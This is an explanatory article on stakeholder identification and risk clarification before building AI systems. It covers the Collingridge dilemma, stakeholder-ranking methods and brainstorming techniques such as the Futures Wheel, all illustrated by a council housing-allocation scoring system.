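# Stakeholder analysis and risk clarification in early AI research and development

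## What is early stakeholder and risk analysis, and why do it before building?

Early stakeholder and risk analysis is work that developers do before building an AI system. They list the people the system could affect, work out how it could hurt them, decide which values the design has to respect, and turn those values into conditions an engineer can check. Sometimes the analysis leads them not to build the system. It applies both to systems with one known use, such as a tool that ranks job applications, and to general-purpose models. Developers of general-purpose models have far less information to work with, because people can put these models to many uses the developers never specified.

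Most of the methods are older than current AI. They come from product safety, policy research on new technologies, and the study of how people use computers, and these fields sometimes use the same word to mean different things.

### The basic terms

A stakeholder is a person, group or other entity that can affect an AI system or be affected by it. Direct stakeholders use, operate or buy the system. Indirect stakeholders rarely or never use it but are still affected by it. Friedman, Kahn and Borning observe in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems* that designers often ignore indirect stakeholders. In their example, designers of computerised medical records considered the insurers, hospitals, doctors and nurses who would work with the records, but thought too little about patients' privacy.

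Harm, hazard and risk are terms from safety engineering. *Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC, 2014), a guide for people who draft standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. That is too narrow for AI, because a system that turns down qualified applicants from one ethnic group harms them without physically injuring anyone or damaging property. Harm therefore has to cover any loss or injury to a person, a group, society or the environment. A hazard is a condition or behaviour of the system that can lead to harm. A risk is a possible harm considered together with its likelihood and severity. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines risk in nearly the same way.

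ISO/IEC break likelihood down further into people's exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chances of avoiding or limiting the harm. This helps a team that has nothing to test yet, because the team can often say who would be exposed and whether they could avoid the harm, even though it cannot measure a failure rate. Risk clarification turns a vague worry ("this could be bad for patients") into a stated chain of hazard, affected people, harm, likelihood and severity.

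Friedman and colleagues define a value as whatever people consider important in life. Van de Poel (2024) cautions in *Design for values* that some people find it important to treat others differently because of their race or gender, but this does not make discrimination morally valuable. A value is better understood as something people have reason to think good or worth protecting, such as privacy or equality. A value norm is what respecting that value requires of a particular system. A design requirement is a checkable technical or organisational condition derived from the norm.

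Suppose a hospital wants an AI system that summarises patients' records. Doctors and nurses are direct stakeholders, and patients are indirect ones. One hazard is that the system copies a psychiatric diagnosis into a summary that goes to the appointments desk. The harm is what the patient suffers if the diagnosis gets out, perhaps losing a job. To state the risk, the team estimates how likely and how severe that harm is. The value at stake is privacy. A norm might be that clinical details reach only the people treating the patient. A requirement might be that summaries for the appointments desk contain no diagnoses, which a tester can check on a sample.

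The norm depends on how the team defines privacy. Van de Poel gives the example of an e-health app. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible and delete it after a time. If it means control, users need an interface for choosing who sees what, and a database has to store their choices. If it means sharing data only where the setting makes it appropriate, such as with a patient's doctor but not their employer, the designers have to build rules for this into the app. Each definition requires different software, so it helps the team to learn this before building.

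### What is still open at the start

The largest open question is whether to build at all. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) point out that research on responsible AI has mostly examined deployed systems, and much less the decision to start. They use "non-development" for an organisation's decision not to build a proposed system, and "abandonment" for a decision to stop building or using one. An organisation that says no before work begins loses the effort spent on the analysis and whatever good the system would have done. Those lost benefits matter, and Chappidi and Singh do not treat abandonment as good or bad in itself. After deployment, a decision to stop tends to be contested. Chappidi and Singh discuss an earlier study of 40 public cases of abandonment, in which Johnson and colleagues found a common six-stage process that they called a campaign.

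The next thing to settle is the objective, which is what the system will predict or optimise. The *International AI Safety Report* uses the term "goal misspecification" for an objective that is an imperfect proxy for what the developer wanted. A hospital looking for its sickest patients might train a model to predict treatment costs, because its records already contain them, and so overlook sick people who get little treatment. Changing the target during planning takes an afternoon, but changing it later requires new labels, training and tests, and staff have to change the routines they built around the old score. Later checks may also miss the mistake. Chappidi and Singh warn that fairness evaluations may not reveal faults in how a team first formulated the problem. In the hospital's case, a test that compares predicted costs with actual costs can show good results for every group even though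 cost is the wrong thing to predict.

Data choices also become difficult to reverse. Chappidi and Singh reviewed academic papers, journalism and industry reports for reasons why organisations stop AI projects or never start them. Several reasons concern data, such as a target variable that nobody can measure, a dataset that is too small, the lack of a trustworthy record of the right answers, or labelling that is too difficult. A team can discover most of these problems while planning. After training, the data have shaped the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its output, and the developer cannot simply remove a single record from them. Correcting a data choice is more expensive for a general-purpose model. Pre-training, the stage in which the model learns patterns from huge amounts of data, takes more computing power than any other stage, and a developer who later decides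 to exclude some of the data may have to repeat it.

The choice of whose concerns to consider, among users and others, can affect a system's basic technical design. Friedman and colleagues describe UrbanSim, a simulation of land use and transport for city planning. Some residents cared a great deal about walkable neighbourhoods, and modelling walking required a finer spatial scale than modelling cars alone. If the developers had heard only from drivers, they could have finished a working model and then found that its spatial units were too coarse to answer pedestrians' questions.

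Limits on use are the last of these decisions, and changing them late can be impossible. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, they cannot recall such a model after release, its safeguards are easier to remove, and people can run it where nobody monitors them. Where late changes are still possible, a rule from product safety applies. ISO/IEC rank three ways of reducing risk: an inherently safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. Design comes first because guards fail or people get round them, and users may not follow instructions. But a safe design is easy to adopt only before the design is settled, so a team that starts its analysis late is left mostly with guards and warnings.

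Some decisions become much harder to change over time than others. A company can reword a usage policy at any time. Default settings tend to persist, even though they look just as easy to change. Friedman and her collaborators reviewed five years of web browsers and found that Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer still accepted all cookies by default in 1999, as they had in 1995, although other cookie controls had improved.

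### The Collingridge dilemma

Changes are easier to make early than late, but early on nobody knows what to change. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, made this problem the centre of his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, and it is now called the Collingridge dilemma.

*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) sets out Collingridge's argument that people can avoid a technology's bad effects only if they know it has or will have them and are able to change it. These conditions seldom hold together. While a technology is young, people can change it but know too little about its effects to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow." Collingridge gives the example of the car, whose design and use were easy to alter in 1908, when nobody could have foreseen the air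 pollution, the lead in petrol or the changes in social life. Those effects are now obvious but very hard to change.

Croy restates this as a formal dilemma:

- Either people try to control a technology by predicting its consequences early, or they try to control it by reacting to consequences as they unfold.
- If they predict early, they fail, because the predictions are unreliable.
- If they react, they fail, because the technology has become rigid.
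- So they fail either way.

The rigidity arises because other technologies come to depend on the first one, so changing it means changing them too. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes a different cause for the unreliability. A young technology is still changing, and its effects appear only as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into social and economic life. Careful thinking at the start therefore cannot remove all of the ignorance, because some of the facts do not exist yet.

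The *International AI Safety Report* describes a similar problem, which it calls the "evidence dilemma". General-purpose AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks emerges slowly. Policymakers may leave society exposed if they wait, or entrench measures that do not work if they act too early. This adds to Collingridge's picture the risk that the remedy can become as hard to change as the technology. The report also describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's results in pre-deployment tests do not reliably predict its usefulness or risk in the real world, so having a finished model to examine helps less than one might hope.

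### Analyse early, stay reversible, repeat

To address his own dilemma, Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to correct rather than better forecasts. People should be able to discover a mistake quickly and undo it cheaply. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he thought that people choose new technologies in ignorance, without even usable probabilities. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list related advice from his work: keep several technical options alive, prefer options with low fixed costs when the cost of fixing a mistake is unknown, and keep scrutinising a technology for as long as debate is possible. He also identified features that make a technology inflexible, including long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. The largest AI models seem to have some of these features, as companies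 have announced data-centre investments of hundreds of billions of dollars for them.

Croy raises a good objection to this. Reversibility costs money, and to decide how much to spend on it, a developer has to predict how frequent and severe the mistakes will be, but Collingridge had ruled out prediction. In 1908, for example, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution, because nobody knew there would be any to monitor. Croy answers that knowledge comes in degrees. People could forecast the effects of an electric car in 1990 much better than those of the first cars, because they had decades of experience with cars. Where knowledge is limited, Croy recommends that developers pursue a varied set of options and make sure that some are easy to reverse.

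This seems right, and it means early analysis is useful but limited. A new tool for ranking job applicants resembles older ones, and a team can learn a lot from their failures. A general-purpose model with new abilities is closer to the car of 1908. In both cases the team analyses what it can, puts more effort into reversibility where its forecasts are weakest, and repeats the analysis as evidence comes in. Van de Poel gives two reasons for repeating it. The first is that products have unanticipated effects. For example, an energy-saving device is cheaper to run, so people may run it more and cancel out the saving. The second is that values change. Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera, made people feel watched even when it was not recording, so designers who had thought about privacy of information now had to think about privacy of space as well.

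Collingridge wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say in it, but, as Genus and Stirling note, he never explained how to identify them in advance.

### Where the methods come from

Technology assessment began in the United States in the 1960s as policy research on the consequences of new technologies, such as supersonic aircraft and genetic screening. Its first audience was government. A later Dutch version, constructive technology assessment, was meant to feed the findings back into the design process while it was still under way.

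The word "stakeholder" came into wide use through management theory, especially R. Edward Freeman's 1984 book *Strategic Management*. Freeman argued that managers should attend to every group that can affect a firm's objectives or is affected by them, not only to shareholders, and the two-way definition of a stakeholder comes from this argument. But his map puts the firm at the centre, which makes it easy to overlook people who have no influence over the firm.

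Value Sensitive Design, which Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn began to develop in the late 1980s and early 1990s, centres on the technology instead, so it includes people like the hospital's patients. It combines conceptual work on what a value means, empirical study of the people involved, and technical study of what a design makes easy or hard. Its founders wanted to influence design "early in and throughout the design process". Van de Poel now counts it, along with similar approaches, among the methods of technology assessment, but says it differs in dealing with specific products and with moral values in particular.

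### The sequence of steps

Put together, these traditions suggest an order of work:

1. Identify the stakeholders, direct and indirect.
2. Clarify the risks to each group, as chains that run from a hazard to a harm with some estimate of likelihood and severity.
3. Choose the value norms, which includes deciding what to do when values or stakeholders conflict.
4. Derive design requirements from the norms. Value-based Engineering, a method linked to the standard IEEE 7000, prescribes detailed steps for this.
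5. Decide whether to proceed, proceed with changes, or stop.

The steps follow a deliberate order. Friedman and colleagues identify stakeholders first, then benefits and harms, and then values, because a list of harms makes it easier to recognise which values are involved. ISO/IEC likewise start with the likely users and others whom the product affects, then consider intended use and foreseeable misuse, and finally identify hazards.

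The decision whether to proceed has the least basis in the older methods. Under ISO/IEC's procedure, designers reduce an intolerable risk until it becomes tolerable, with no separate step for abandoning the product. Friedman and colleagues, though, quote the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who complained in 1972 that technologists asked only how to make things safe, while an ordinary person might ask "Do we need these things?" The decision comes last in the list because it draws on evidence from the earlier steps, but a team can make it sooner. If the hospital finds while clarifying risks that it has no trustworthy records to check the summaries against, it can stop before anyone writes a requirement.

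## How do developers work out who will be affected?

People who list stakeholders from memory tend to write down the customer and the users they have met. Methods for identifying stakeholders help a team find the people it would otherwise miss. Some also help the team decide whose situation to study first, but a method that does one of these tasks well can do the other badly.

For example, a city council with far more applicants for social housing than empty flats might plan a system that scores each applicant's need, so that caseworkers can offer flats to the highest scorers first. An outside company would train the system on ten years of past applications and decisions. The company would pay contract workers to read the old files and label them for things like eviction or domestic violence.

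### Direct and indirect stakeholders

Designers who follow Value Sensitive Design list the direct stakeholders first and then the indirect ones. For the council, the direct stakeholders are the housing managers who buy the system and the caseworkers who read its scores. The indirect stakeholders include applicants who score too low to get a flat, their children, the neighbours of applicants who do get one, and the hostel owners the council pays by the night to house families who are still waiting.

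The line between the two groups can be arbitrary. An applicant who fills in an online form and sees a score on the screen is a user, but an applicant whose caseworker types in the same answers is not. A wrong score would harm both in the same way. The labels help a team look beyond its users, but they are a poor guide to who matters more.

People who never apply are harder to find. Some do not know they qualify, some cannot manage the form, and some avoid public offices. They do not appear in the files, so the system learns to recognize need only from people who did apply. A team will list them only if it notices that not being scored also affects people.

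Developers can also easily forget the people whose work or data went into the system. Miller (2022), in *Stakeholder-accountability model for artificial intelligence projects*, notes that contract workers who label data may suffer psychological harm from handling sensitive material. The council's labellers would face this risk because they would spend their days reading about abuse.

Checklists of roles help developers work out who will be affected. *Who or what should be considered stakeholders for AI-enabled systems?*, a guide to a British defence tool, lists creators, operators, executors, decision subjects, data subjects and examiners. In the housing case, data subjects include the past applicants whose files would train the system, and examiners include the auditors and courts that might review it. The *Glossary* from AEQUITAS, a European project on fairness in AI, adds people who hold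 information the designers need. For example, a night shelter might be able to tell the council who never applies and why.

Developers can also find these people by following the supply chain. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) traces it from the companies that provide computing, data and models, through intermediaries, to the firms that deal with users and the users themselves. If the council's supplier had built its product on another company's language model, that company could change the scores with an update, perhaps without the council knowing.

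For *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) interviewed 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers. They define secondary stakeholders as people who influence AI systems broadly but have no direct contract with one, and from the interviews they identified three types: the reluctant data contributor, the unsupported activist and the well-intentioned practitioner. "Sabrina", a volunteer moderator, knew that companies were training language models on her online community's posts, but she could keep her work out of the training data only by leaving the community. "Fiona", a paid moderator on contract, did not realise that her work was training an AI system. "Katie" stopped labelling images when she reached photographs of border crossings, and later campaigned for data workers. The practitioners wanted to inform people and get their consent, but could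 not see how to do it for everyone whose data they used.

Fiona doesn't fit the definition neatly, as the researchers acknowledge, because she had a contract, but it didn't mention AI. Twelve interviews can reveal kinds of people that a list leaves out, but not how common they are. The researchers also recruited through researchers' chat groups, advocacy mailing lists and moderators' forums, so they were unlikely to reach anyone who didn't know their data was being used. Most of the council's past applicants are in that position.

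### Power, legitimacy and urgency

A list of fifteen groups is too long to study all at once, so teams rank it. The best-known ranking comes from management research. Mitchell, Agle and Wood (1997), in *Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience*, start from Freeman's broad definition and sort stakeholders by three attributes. Power is the ability to impose one's will on the firm, through force, money or symbolic means such as media attention. Legitimacy is a general perception that the stakeholder's actions are proper by society's norms. Urgency has two parts: delay is unacceptable to the stakeholder, and the claim is very important to them. The three attributes combine into seven classes:

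- **One attribute, low priority:** dormant (power), discretionary (legitimacy) or demanding (urgency).
- **Two attributes, moderate priority:** dominant (power and legitimacy), dangerous (power and urgency) or dependent (legitimacy and urgency).
- **All three, high priority:** definitive.

Mitchell and colleagues meant the ranking mainly as a prediction. They expected managers to give more attention to groups that seem to have more of the attributes, but said they were not arguing that managers should attend to any particular class. In project management, the prediction has become advice. PMI (2026), a professional body for project managers, recommends giving higher priority to stakeholders who have more of the three attributes. A developer who follows that advice gives most attention to the people who, according to the prediction, would have received it anyway.

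The ranking also depends on what people perceive. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of people living near a nuclear plant that is about to melt down. They have an extremely serious claim but may not press it, because they may not know about the danger. Similarly, people who never apply for housing have a legitimate claim on the council but are not asking for anything, so managers will see at most one attribute, legitimacy.

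The power-interest grid is simpler and has the same weakness. PMI describes it as grouping stakeholders by how much influence they have and how much they care. The usual advice is to manage powerful and interested people closely, keep powerful but uninterested people satisfied, keep interested but powerless people informed, and only monitor the rest. The council's managers go in the first group and the people who never apply go in the last. People who have never heard of a system cannot care about it, so a team that measures interest this way will mistake their lack of knowledge for indifference.

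Both methods are still useful for showing who could stop the project. If caseworkers distrust the scores, they can ignore them, and the council will have paid for nothing. A team needs to know this early, but should not confuse it with knowing whom the system could hurt.

### Harm as a fourth criterion

One proposed fix is to also count harm, meaning how far a project could damage a stakeholder's interests. *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (Jauhar, Phalnikar and colleagues, 2024) adopts a four-part test that includes harm, which it credits to another paper by Miller. Anyone with at least two of the four attributes counts as important. The paper applies the test to a tool that predicts whether prisoners awaiting trial will commit crimes. Judicial officers qualify through their authority, and the prisoners qualify because the tool could harm them directly and their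 claim is urgent. The second example is software that helps general pathologists diagnose cancer. Doctors and data scientists count because they have power and expertise, and patients count because a wrong result could kill them.

To judge how bad a harm would be, a team has to consider who would suffer it. *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (2020) points to people's vulnerability and to how much control they have over the system and their dealings with it. A low score delays a family with savings, but it may put a family leaving a violent home back on the street, and that family cannot challenge a score nobody tells them about.

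The table ranks six of the council's stakeholders twice, first by how many of Mitchell and colleagues' attributes each group has and then by the worst harm it could plausibly suffer.

| Group | Attributes a manager would probably see | Priority by attributes | Worst plausible harm | Priority by harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing managers | Power, legitimacy, urgency | High | Wasted money, public criticism | Low |
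| Caseworkers | Power, legitimacy | Moderate | Blame for offers they did not choose | Moderate |
| Hostel owners | Power, legitimacy | Moderate | Lost income | Low |
| Applicants with low scores | Legitimacy, urgency | Moderate | More months in unsafe housing or on the street | High |
| People who never apply | Legitimacy | Low | The same, with no decision to appeal against | High |
| Data labellers | Legitimacy | Low | Psychological injury | Moderate |

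Ranking stakeholders by how many attributes they have puts the managers first and the people who never apply near the bottom, tied with the labellers. Ranking them by harm roughly reverses this order. It also moves applicants with low scores above the hostel owners, with whom they tied in the first ranking.

If harm is added as another attribute, people who never apply and the labellers each have two, so both groups now count as important. Applicants with low scores have three, the same as the managers. But someone sleeping rough who has never applied still ranks below a housing manager. If the purpose is to find out whom the system could hurt, harm has to be the main criterion. A team is probably better off with two lists, one of the people whose risk of harm it must study first and one of the people whose cooperation it needs.

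Jauhar and colleagues admit that these classifications are subjective, so another team could fill in the table differently. They think the exact label hardly matters as long as a group gets onto the list, but it does matter if the labels decide who gets a team's limited time. They are more careful about when to involve people. They would consider urgency first, then expertise, and power last, although they expect powerful people to get involved regardless.

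Douglas et al. (2025) suggest checking any ranking by asking who decides about a risk, who benefits from it and who is exposed to it. One party can have more than one of these roles. The council decides to use the scores and benefits from faster decisions, while the applicants carry most of the risk and have no say. If a decision can harm people who had no part in it, the team should be suspicious of a ranking that places those people low.

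### Questions about who has been left out

Werner Ulrich, a Swiss planning theorist, argued in his 1983 book *Critical Heuristics of Social Planning* that every plan rests on judgements about what and whom to consider, and that planners rarely state them. He proposed twelve questions to make these boundary judgements explicit. They cover whose interests a system serves, who controls it, whose knowledge counts, and how its designers justify it to people who must live with it but had no part in planning it. Planners answer each question twice, once for how things are and once for how they ought to be.

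The council might have to answer, if asked whom the housing system serves, that it serves the housing department, which wants to fill flats faster, but ought to serve people in housing need. If asked how it measures success, the council might answer that it counts the days a flat stands empty, but ought to count how many people get out of dangerous homes. Comparing these two measures draws attention to the people who never apply, because a department can fill every flat quickly without reaching any of them.

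Ulrich's questions are good at exposing a boundary that everyone on a team takes for granted. They do not produce a ranking, and a team that answers them alone can judge itself too favorably. To correct for this, Ulrich proposed letting ordinary people who bear the consequences of a plan use the same questions to challenge the experts, who have no special authority over what the plan ought to include.

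The Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for data science and AI, has put several of these ideas into a procedure for public bodies. The Alan Turing Institute's *Stakeholder Engagement Process* begins with a stakeholder analysis in four parts:

1. Describe the system, where people will use it, and the data that will train it.
2. Identify who may affect the project and whom it may affect.
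3. Make a first assessment of what it could do to them.
4. Assess each group's relative interests, rights, vulnerabilities and advantages.

The team then reflects on its own position, and finally sets an objective for involving stakeholders and picks a method.

The institute's definition of a stakeholder covers people whose characteristics give them an advantage or make them vulnerable, so a team looks for vulnerable groups from the start. *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022) lists questions for the fourth part, including which groups are most and least powerful and which have limited influence. Mitchell and colleagues collect the same facts, but here a team can use them to notice people it would otherwise ignore.

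In the reflection step, team members ask how their education, income, background and workplace affect their ability to recognise who is at risk. If everyone designing the council's system owns a home, they may not realise that someone moving between friends' sofas has no address to put on the form. *AI Sustainability in Practice Part One* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023) turns this step into a workshop exercise for civil servants, using a case about AI in urban planning. Reflection can help a team realise that it has a blind spot, but usually doesn't reveal what the team is missing.

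For that the team has to talk to other people, and this is where the procedure has a weak point. The team first judges how risky its project is and then decides how much outside involvement that risk justifies. The Alan Turing Institute gives the example of a spam filter, which may need little. The approach saves effort, but a team that underestimates the harm will also involve fewer of the people who could correct it. The institute partly guards against this by advising every team to give serious consideration to involving the people affected, whatever the stakes, and it warns against consultation that is only cosmetic. (Companies already consult stakeholders fairly often, though Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, suggest that their purposes may differ from those in guidance on responsible AI.)

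How developers try to involve people also affects who takes part. The institute notes that app notifications miss people without smartphones and online surveys miss people without internet access. Letters reach some of these people but are slow, and none of the three methods would reach someone with no phone and no address.

### Is everyone a stakeholder?

A common objection to all these methods is that the list of affected people has no end. The council's system also affects taxpayers, private tenants whose rents depend partly on how many people the council houses, and employers whose staff need somewhere to live. Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues (2026) note in *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* that researchers in Value Sensitive Design have conceded that, in theory, every human being could be an indirect stakeholder. Those researchers responded by telling designers to pick out "key"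 stakeholders, meaning people the technology significantly affects, but this leaves the choice to each designer's discretion.

The 2026 paper tests the Value Sensitive Design definition with thought experiments about a tool that judges use in sentencing to predict whether a convicted defendant will reoffend. The researchers state the definition as two premises. The first is that a person is a stakeholder if and only if they interact with the tool or it affects them. The second is that designers should value a person's perspective if and only if that person is a stakeholder. The thought experiments apply these premises to different people.

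Ajmani and colleagues conclude that it is too broad to define stakeholders as everyone who uses a tool or is affected by it, and then expect designers to value every stakeholder's perspective. For a tool that predicts reoffending, designers would have to value the perspective of a judge who uses it, which seems right. But they would also have to value the perspective of a for-profit prison's owner, because the owner makes more money if the tool predicts too much reoffending, and Ajmani and colleagues find this absurd.

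To show that the definition is also too narrow, they imagine a "divine alien legislator" whom the people of Earth have elected to make policy for them. The alien lives light years away and does not care what happens on Earth. It neither interacts with the tool nor feels any effect from it, so the definition does not count it as a stakeholder. Yet many people would think that designers should listen to an elected lawmaker.

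The prison owner is a problem only because of the second premise, which gives everyone on the list a claim to be heard. Without that premise, a team has good reasons to list the owner, because it should know who would profit from its mistakes and might lobby for them. The same is true of the council's hostel owners, who earn more the longer families wait. Mitchell and colleagues likewise wanted managers to identify groups they called dangerous, such as terrorists, without acknowledging their claims. The alien legislator is a problem only for a definition limited to those who interact with the system or are affected by it. Freeman's definition also covers anyone who can affect the system, including a lawmaker who can ban it. The experiments are therefore a better argument for separating the list from the right to be heard than for shortening the list.

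Ajmani and colleagues also test two ways to limit whose views count. The first is legitimacy, which means designers owe a hearing only to people to whom the system has a moral or contractual obligation. This excludes the prison owner, who is not a client and has only the basic rights that everyone has. The researchers say the test includes the alien, because voters chose the alien to make such policies, but this seems to assume that designers owe elected lawmakers a hearing. The contractual part of the test works badly in the housing case, because it includes the software supplier, who has a contract, but not the person who never applies. The test must then rely on moral obligations, which people disagree about. Hopkins and colleagues left legitimacy out of their analysis, partly because neither law nor custom has yet settled who has a legitimate claim in AI supply chains.

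Their second limit comes from critical race theory, the study of how law and institutions sustain racial inequality. Designers give priority to marginalised groups within the problem the system addresses, so a person from a racial minority with an earlier conviction takes priority over the prison owner. The rule clearly supports putting housing applicants above housing managers, but it helps less in choosing between applicants, because many of them are marginalised in some way.

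Hopkins and colleagues count people as stakeholders if they have "something at risk" in the system. This rule is easy to apply and keeps attention on what people could lose. But it needs a threshold, because even a taxpayer has something at risk, if only a few pence. Hopkins and colleagues also exclude regulators, who so far have little influence on AI supply chains. A housing team that did the same could overlook the court that might overturn its decisions.

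The objection looks weaker once a team lists groups instead of individuals. "Local taxpayers" takes one line, however many there are, and adding it takes almost no effort. Studying or consulting a group costs money, so a team can sensibly stop when another group would add no new harm, value or way for the project to fail. Employers probably add nothing that the applicants have not already brought up, but people who never apply belong on the list because no other group on it is harmed by never having had a score.

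### Who can speak for people who cannot take part?

Some of the people on a good list of affected people cannot come to a meeting. Children are the simplest case, because most have parents who share their interests, such as the family's need for a flat. Ajmani and colleagues cite a study by Stapleton and colleagues in which involving parents gave designers a better understanding of the possible flaws in child-welfare algorithms. But in child welfare the parent may be the person under investigation, so a parent cannot be the child's only representative. Teachers, doctors and children's charities can partly make up for this, and older children can often speak for themselves.

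Future people cannot choose a representative or correct one who misrepresents them. Ulrich's twelve questions include who should act as a witness for people who bear a plan's consequences but have no part in it, and he later extended this to future generations and nature. Wales has made the role official with a Future Generations Commissioner, whose job includes making public bodies consider the long-term effects of their decisions. A smaller project can give the role to one team member. In the housing case, that person would speak for someone applying ten years from now, whose score may come from a model trained partly on its own earlier rankings. They might press for a date by which the council must check the model against new evidence or switch it off.

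Animals and the natural environment depend entirely on guardians. ForHumanity's *Identifying and Engaging with Stakeholders for an AI System Project* (2025) has a separate appendix on the environment. Mitchell and colleagues describe how, after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska, local residents, marine mammals and birds had urgent and legitimate claims but almost no power over the company. Their claims began to count when the state government and the courts took them up. A guardian therefore needs some power as well as sympathy. The housing system barely affects animals, except for pets that a family would have to give up to move into a flat that bans them, and the family can raise that problem itself.

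Dispersed groups are hardest for the council. Kaminski and Malgieri, in *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, describe a shift in privacy and AI law towards recognising harm to groups and letting those groups take part in governance. Participation works best for groups that already have organisations. Jauhar and colleagues suggest that civil society groups can represent prisoners awaiting trial, and that officials and politicians may also be legitimate proxies for marginalised people. People who never apply for housing have no association, and many would not describe themselves as a group.

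The easiest proxy to find may not share the interests of the people it is meant to represent. The council probably already meets a tenants' association, but its members have flats, and some may want the next empty one for a grown-up son or daughter. A night shelter or a food bank knows more about people outside the system, but it may have a council contract it does not want to lose. Before relying on a proxy, a team should find out how the proxy learns what people want, what it stands to gain, and whether those people could object if it misrepresented them. The council could also look for people who went years without applying before they finally did, and ask what had kept them away.

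## How can risks be identified when there is no system to test?

After a team identifies whom its system could affect, it has to work out what could happen to them. It can't yet measure error rates or watch anyone use the software, so it works from a description of the planned system, scenarios of how people might use it, and records of what went wrong elsewhere. Several procedures help turn this material into specific risks, and some take far more effort than others. *Futures Wheels* (2024), a British government worksheet, allows ninety minutes for one procedure. For another, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, needed eight months of monthly meetings just to gather information about an insulin pump.

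### What a team can work from

The first step is to write a plain description of what the system will do and what people will do with it. In the council's case, an applicant, or a caseworker interviewing them, fills in a form, and the software turns the answers into a score. When a flat becomes available, a caseworker sees the ten highest-scoring households that need a flat of that size and offers it to one of them. Even this short description reveals that nobody has decided how the software will treat a blank answer, or whether a caseworker may choose someone outside the top ten.

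The description covers normal operation, so the team also needs scenarios. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, describe scenarios as narratives about plausible futures, such as short stories, grounded in real developments. They think scenarios suit members of the public, who can draw on their own lives. Some scenarios should cover foreseeable misuse, which need not be malicious. A kind caseworker might coach applicants on which answers raise the score. An overworked manager might tell staff to close every file that scores below 40, although the council bought the scores only to rank applicants. Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025), in *ECHO*, use "deployment bias" for problems that arise when people use a model outside its intended setting, often by letting it make decisions it was only meant to assist with.

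Incidents in similar systems are the closest thing to test results a team has at this stage. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) mentions a scheme that Austria's employment office introduced in 2018 to estimate people's chances of finding work. Its designers took the weights from historical data, and it rated women's chances lower than men's. The council's supplier also plans to train on past cases, so the council should find out whose applications its caseworkers used to turn down.

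Incident records are much better for finding hazards than for estimating how likely they are. *CORTEX* (2025), a scoring scheme for AI risks, bases likelihood on how often each kind of problem appears in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports. The most-reported quarter of these problems get the top score of 5. The scheme cross-checks its scores against two other sources, but a count of reports still isn't a rate, because nobody knows how many systems ran without trouble. The count also misses harms that victims don't notice. For example, a family that waits six extra months because a system gave it a low score will probably never know why, so it won't report the problem.

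Whatever the source, the team has to state each risk precisely enough to act on. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, told workshop teams to describe each risk so that another developer could understand it without further explanation and design a mitigation. For a chatbot companion, "mental health" was too vague, but "sycophantic relationships with the companion" was specific enough. For the council, "unfairness" is too vague, but "applicants who leave the question about violence blank get the same score as applicants who answer no" would be specific enough.

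### The Futures Wheel

*The Futures Wheel* (Glenn, 2021) describes a brainstorming method that Glenn invented as a student in 1971. The leader writes a trend or event in the middle of a sheet of paper, then writes its direct consequences in a ring around it as the group names them. The leader then tells the group to forget the middle and give the most likely consequences of each item in the first ring. These form a second ring, and the group can go on to a third. In a British worksheet for the method, groups of four to eight people spend ten minutes on each ring, and the rings cover consequences within one year, in two to five years, and in five to fifteen years or more. Everyone then discusses who might win and who might lose.

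Govers and colleagues apply the wheel to AI by putting widespread use of the system in the middle. The council might write "every housing offer follows the score". One direct consequence is that caseworkers spend less time reading files. In the second ring, mistakes on the forms go unnoticed and new caseworkers never learn to judge need for themselves. In the third, the council can't switch the system off because nobody is left who could do the work without it, a risk that is easy to miss in a discussion of error rates.

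Glenn notes that later consequences sometimes lead back to the starting point, as when new roads attract more drivers, who cause congestion, which leads to more roads. The housing wheel could contain such a loop. Applicants learn which answers matter, so people helped by a charity fill in better forms and get more of the flats. If the supplier then retrains the model on those decisions, the model may learn to treat a well-completed form as a sign of need.

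Some leaders add an item only if everybody finds it plausible. Glenn quotes Peter Wagschal, who calls this the "rule of unanimity". The rule keeps out wild speculation, but it lets one person keep a harm off the list when only one other person has seen it. If a night-shelter worker says some applicants give a false address because they are hiding from someone, four software engineers may find this far-fetched. It seems safer to write everything down first and mark the disagreements.

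The futures wheel has no way to show how probable a consequence is. The later Futures Polygon method, described in The Millennium Project's *The Futures Polygon*, was an attempt to add one. Glenn also warns that a group can mistake a correlation for a cause, and that the results are no better than the participants' judgement.

### Empathy Mapping

A Futures Wheel traces a system's effects on society, while Empathy Mapping focuses on one person. The team picks a stakeholder and writes down what that person sees, says, does, hears, thinks and feels. Govers and colleagues had each team do this for two stakeholders, one they could relate to and one they couldn't.

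Suppose the council's team maps a woman who lives with a violent partner and applies on her phone. She sees a question about violence at home. She hears from a friend that the council checks people's answers. She thinks a letter or call might reach her partner and feels frightened, so she leaves the question blank. When a caseworker rings, she says only that things are "a bit difficult". The team has now found a risk that wasn't in the system description. A blank answer can mean that the applicant is in great danger, and software that treats it as a "no" will give her a low score.

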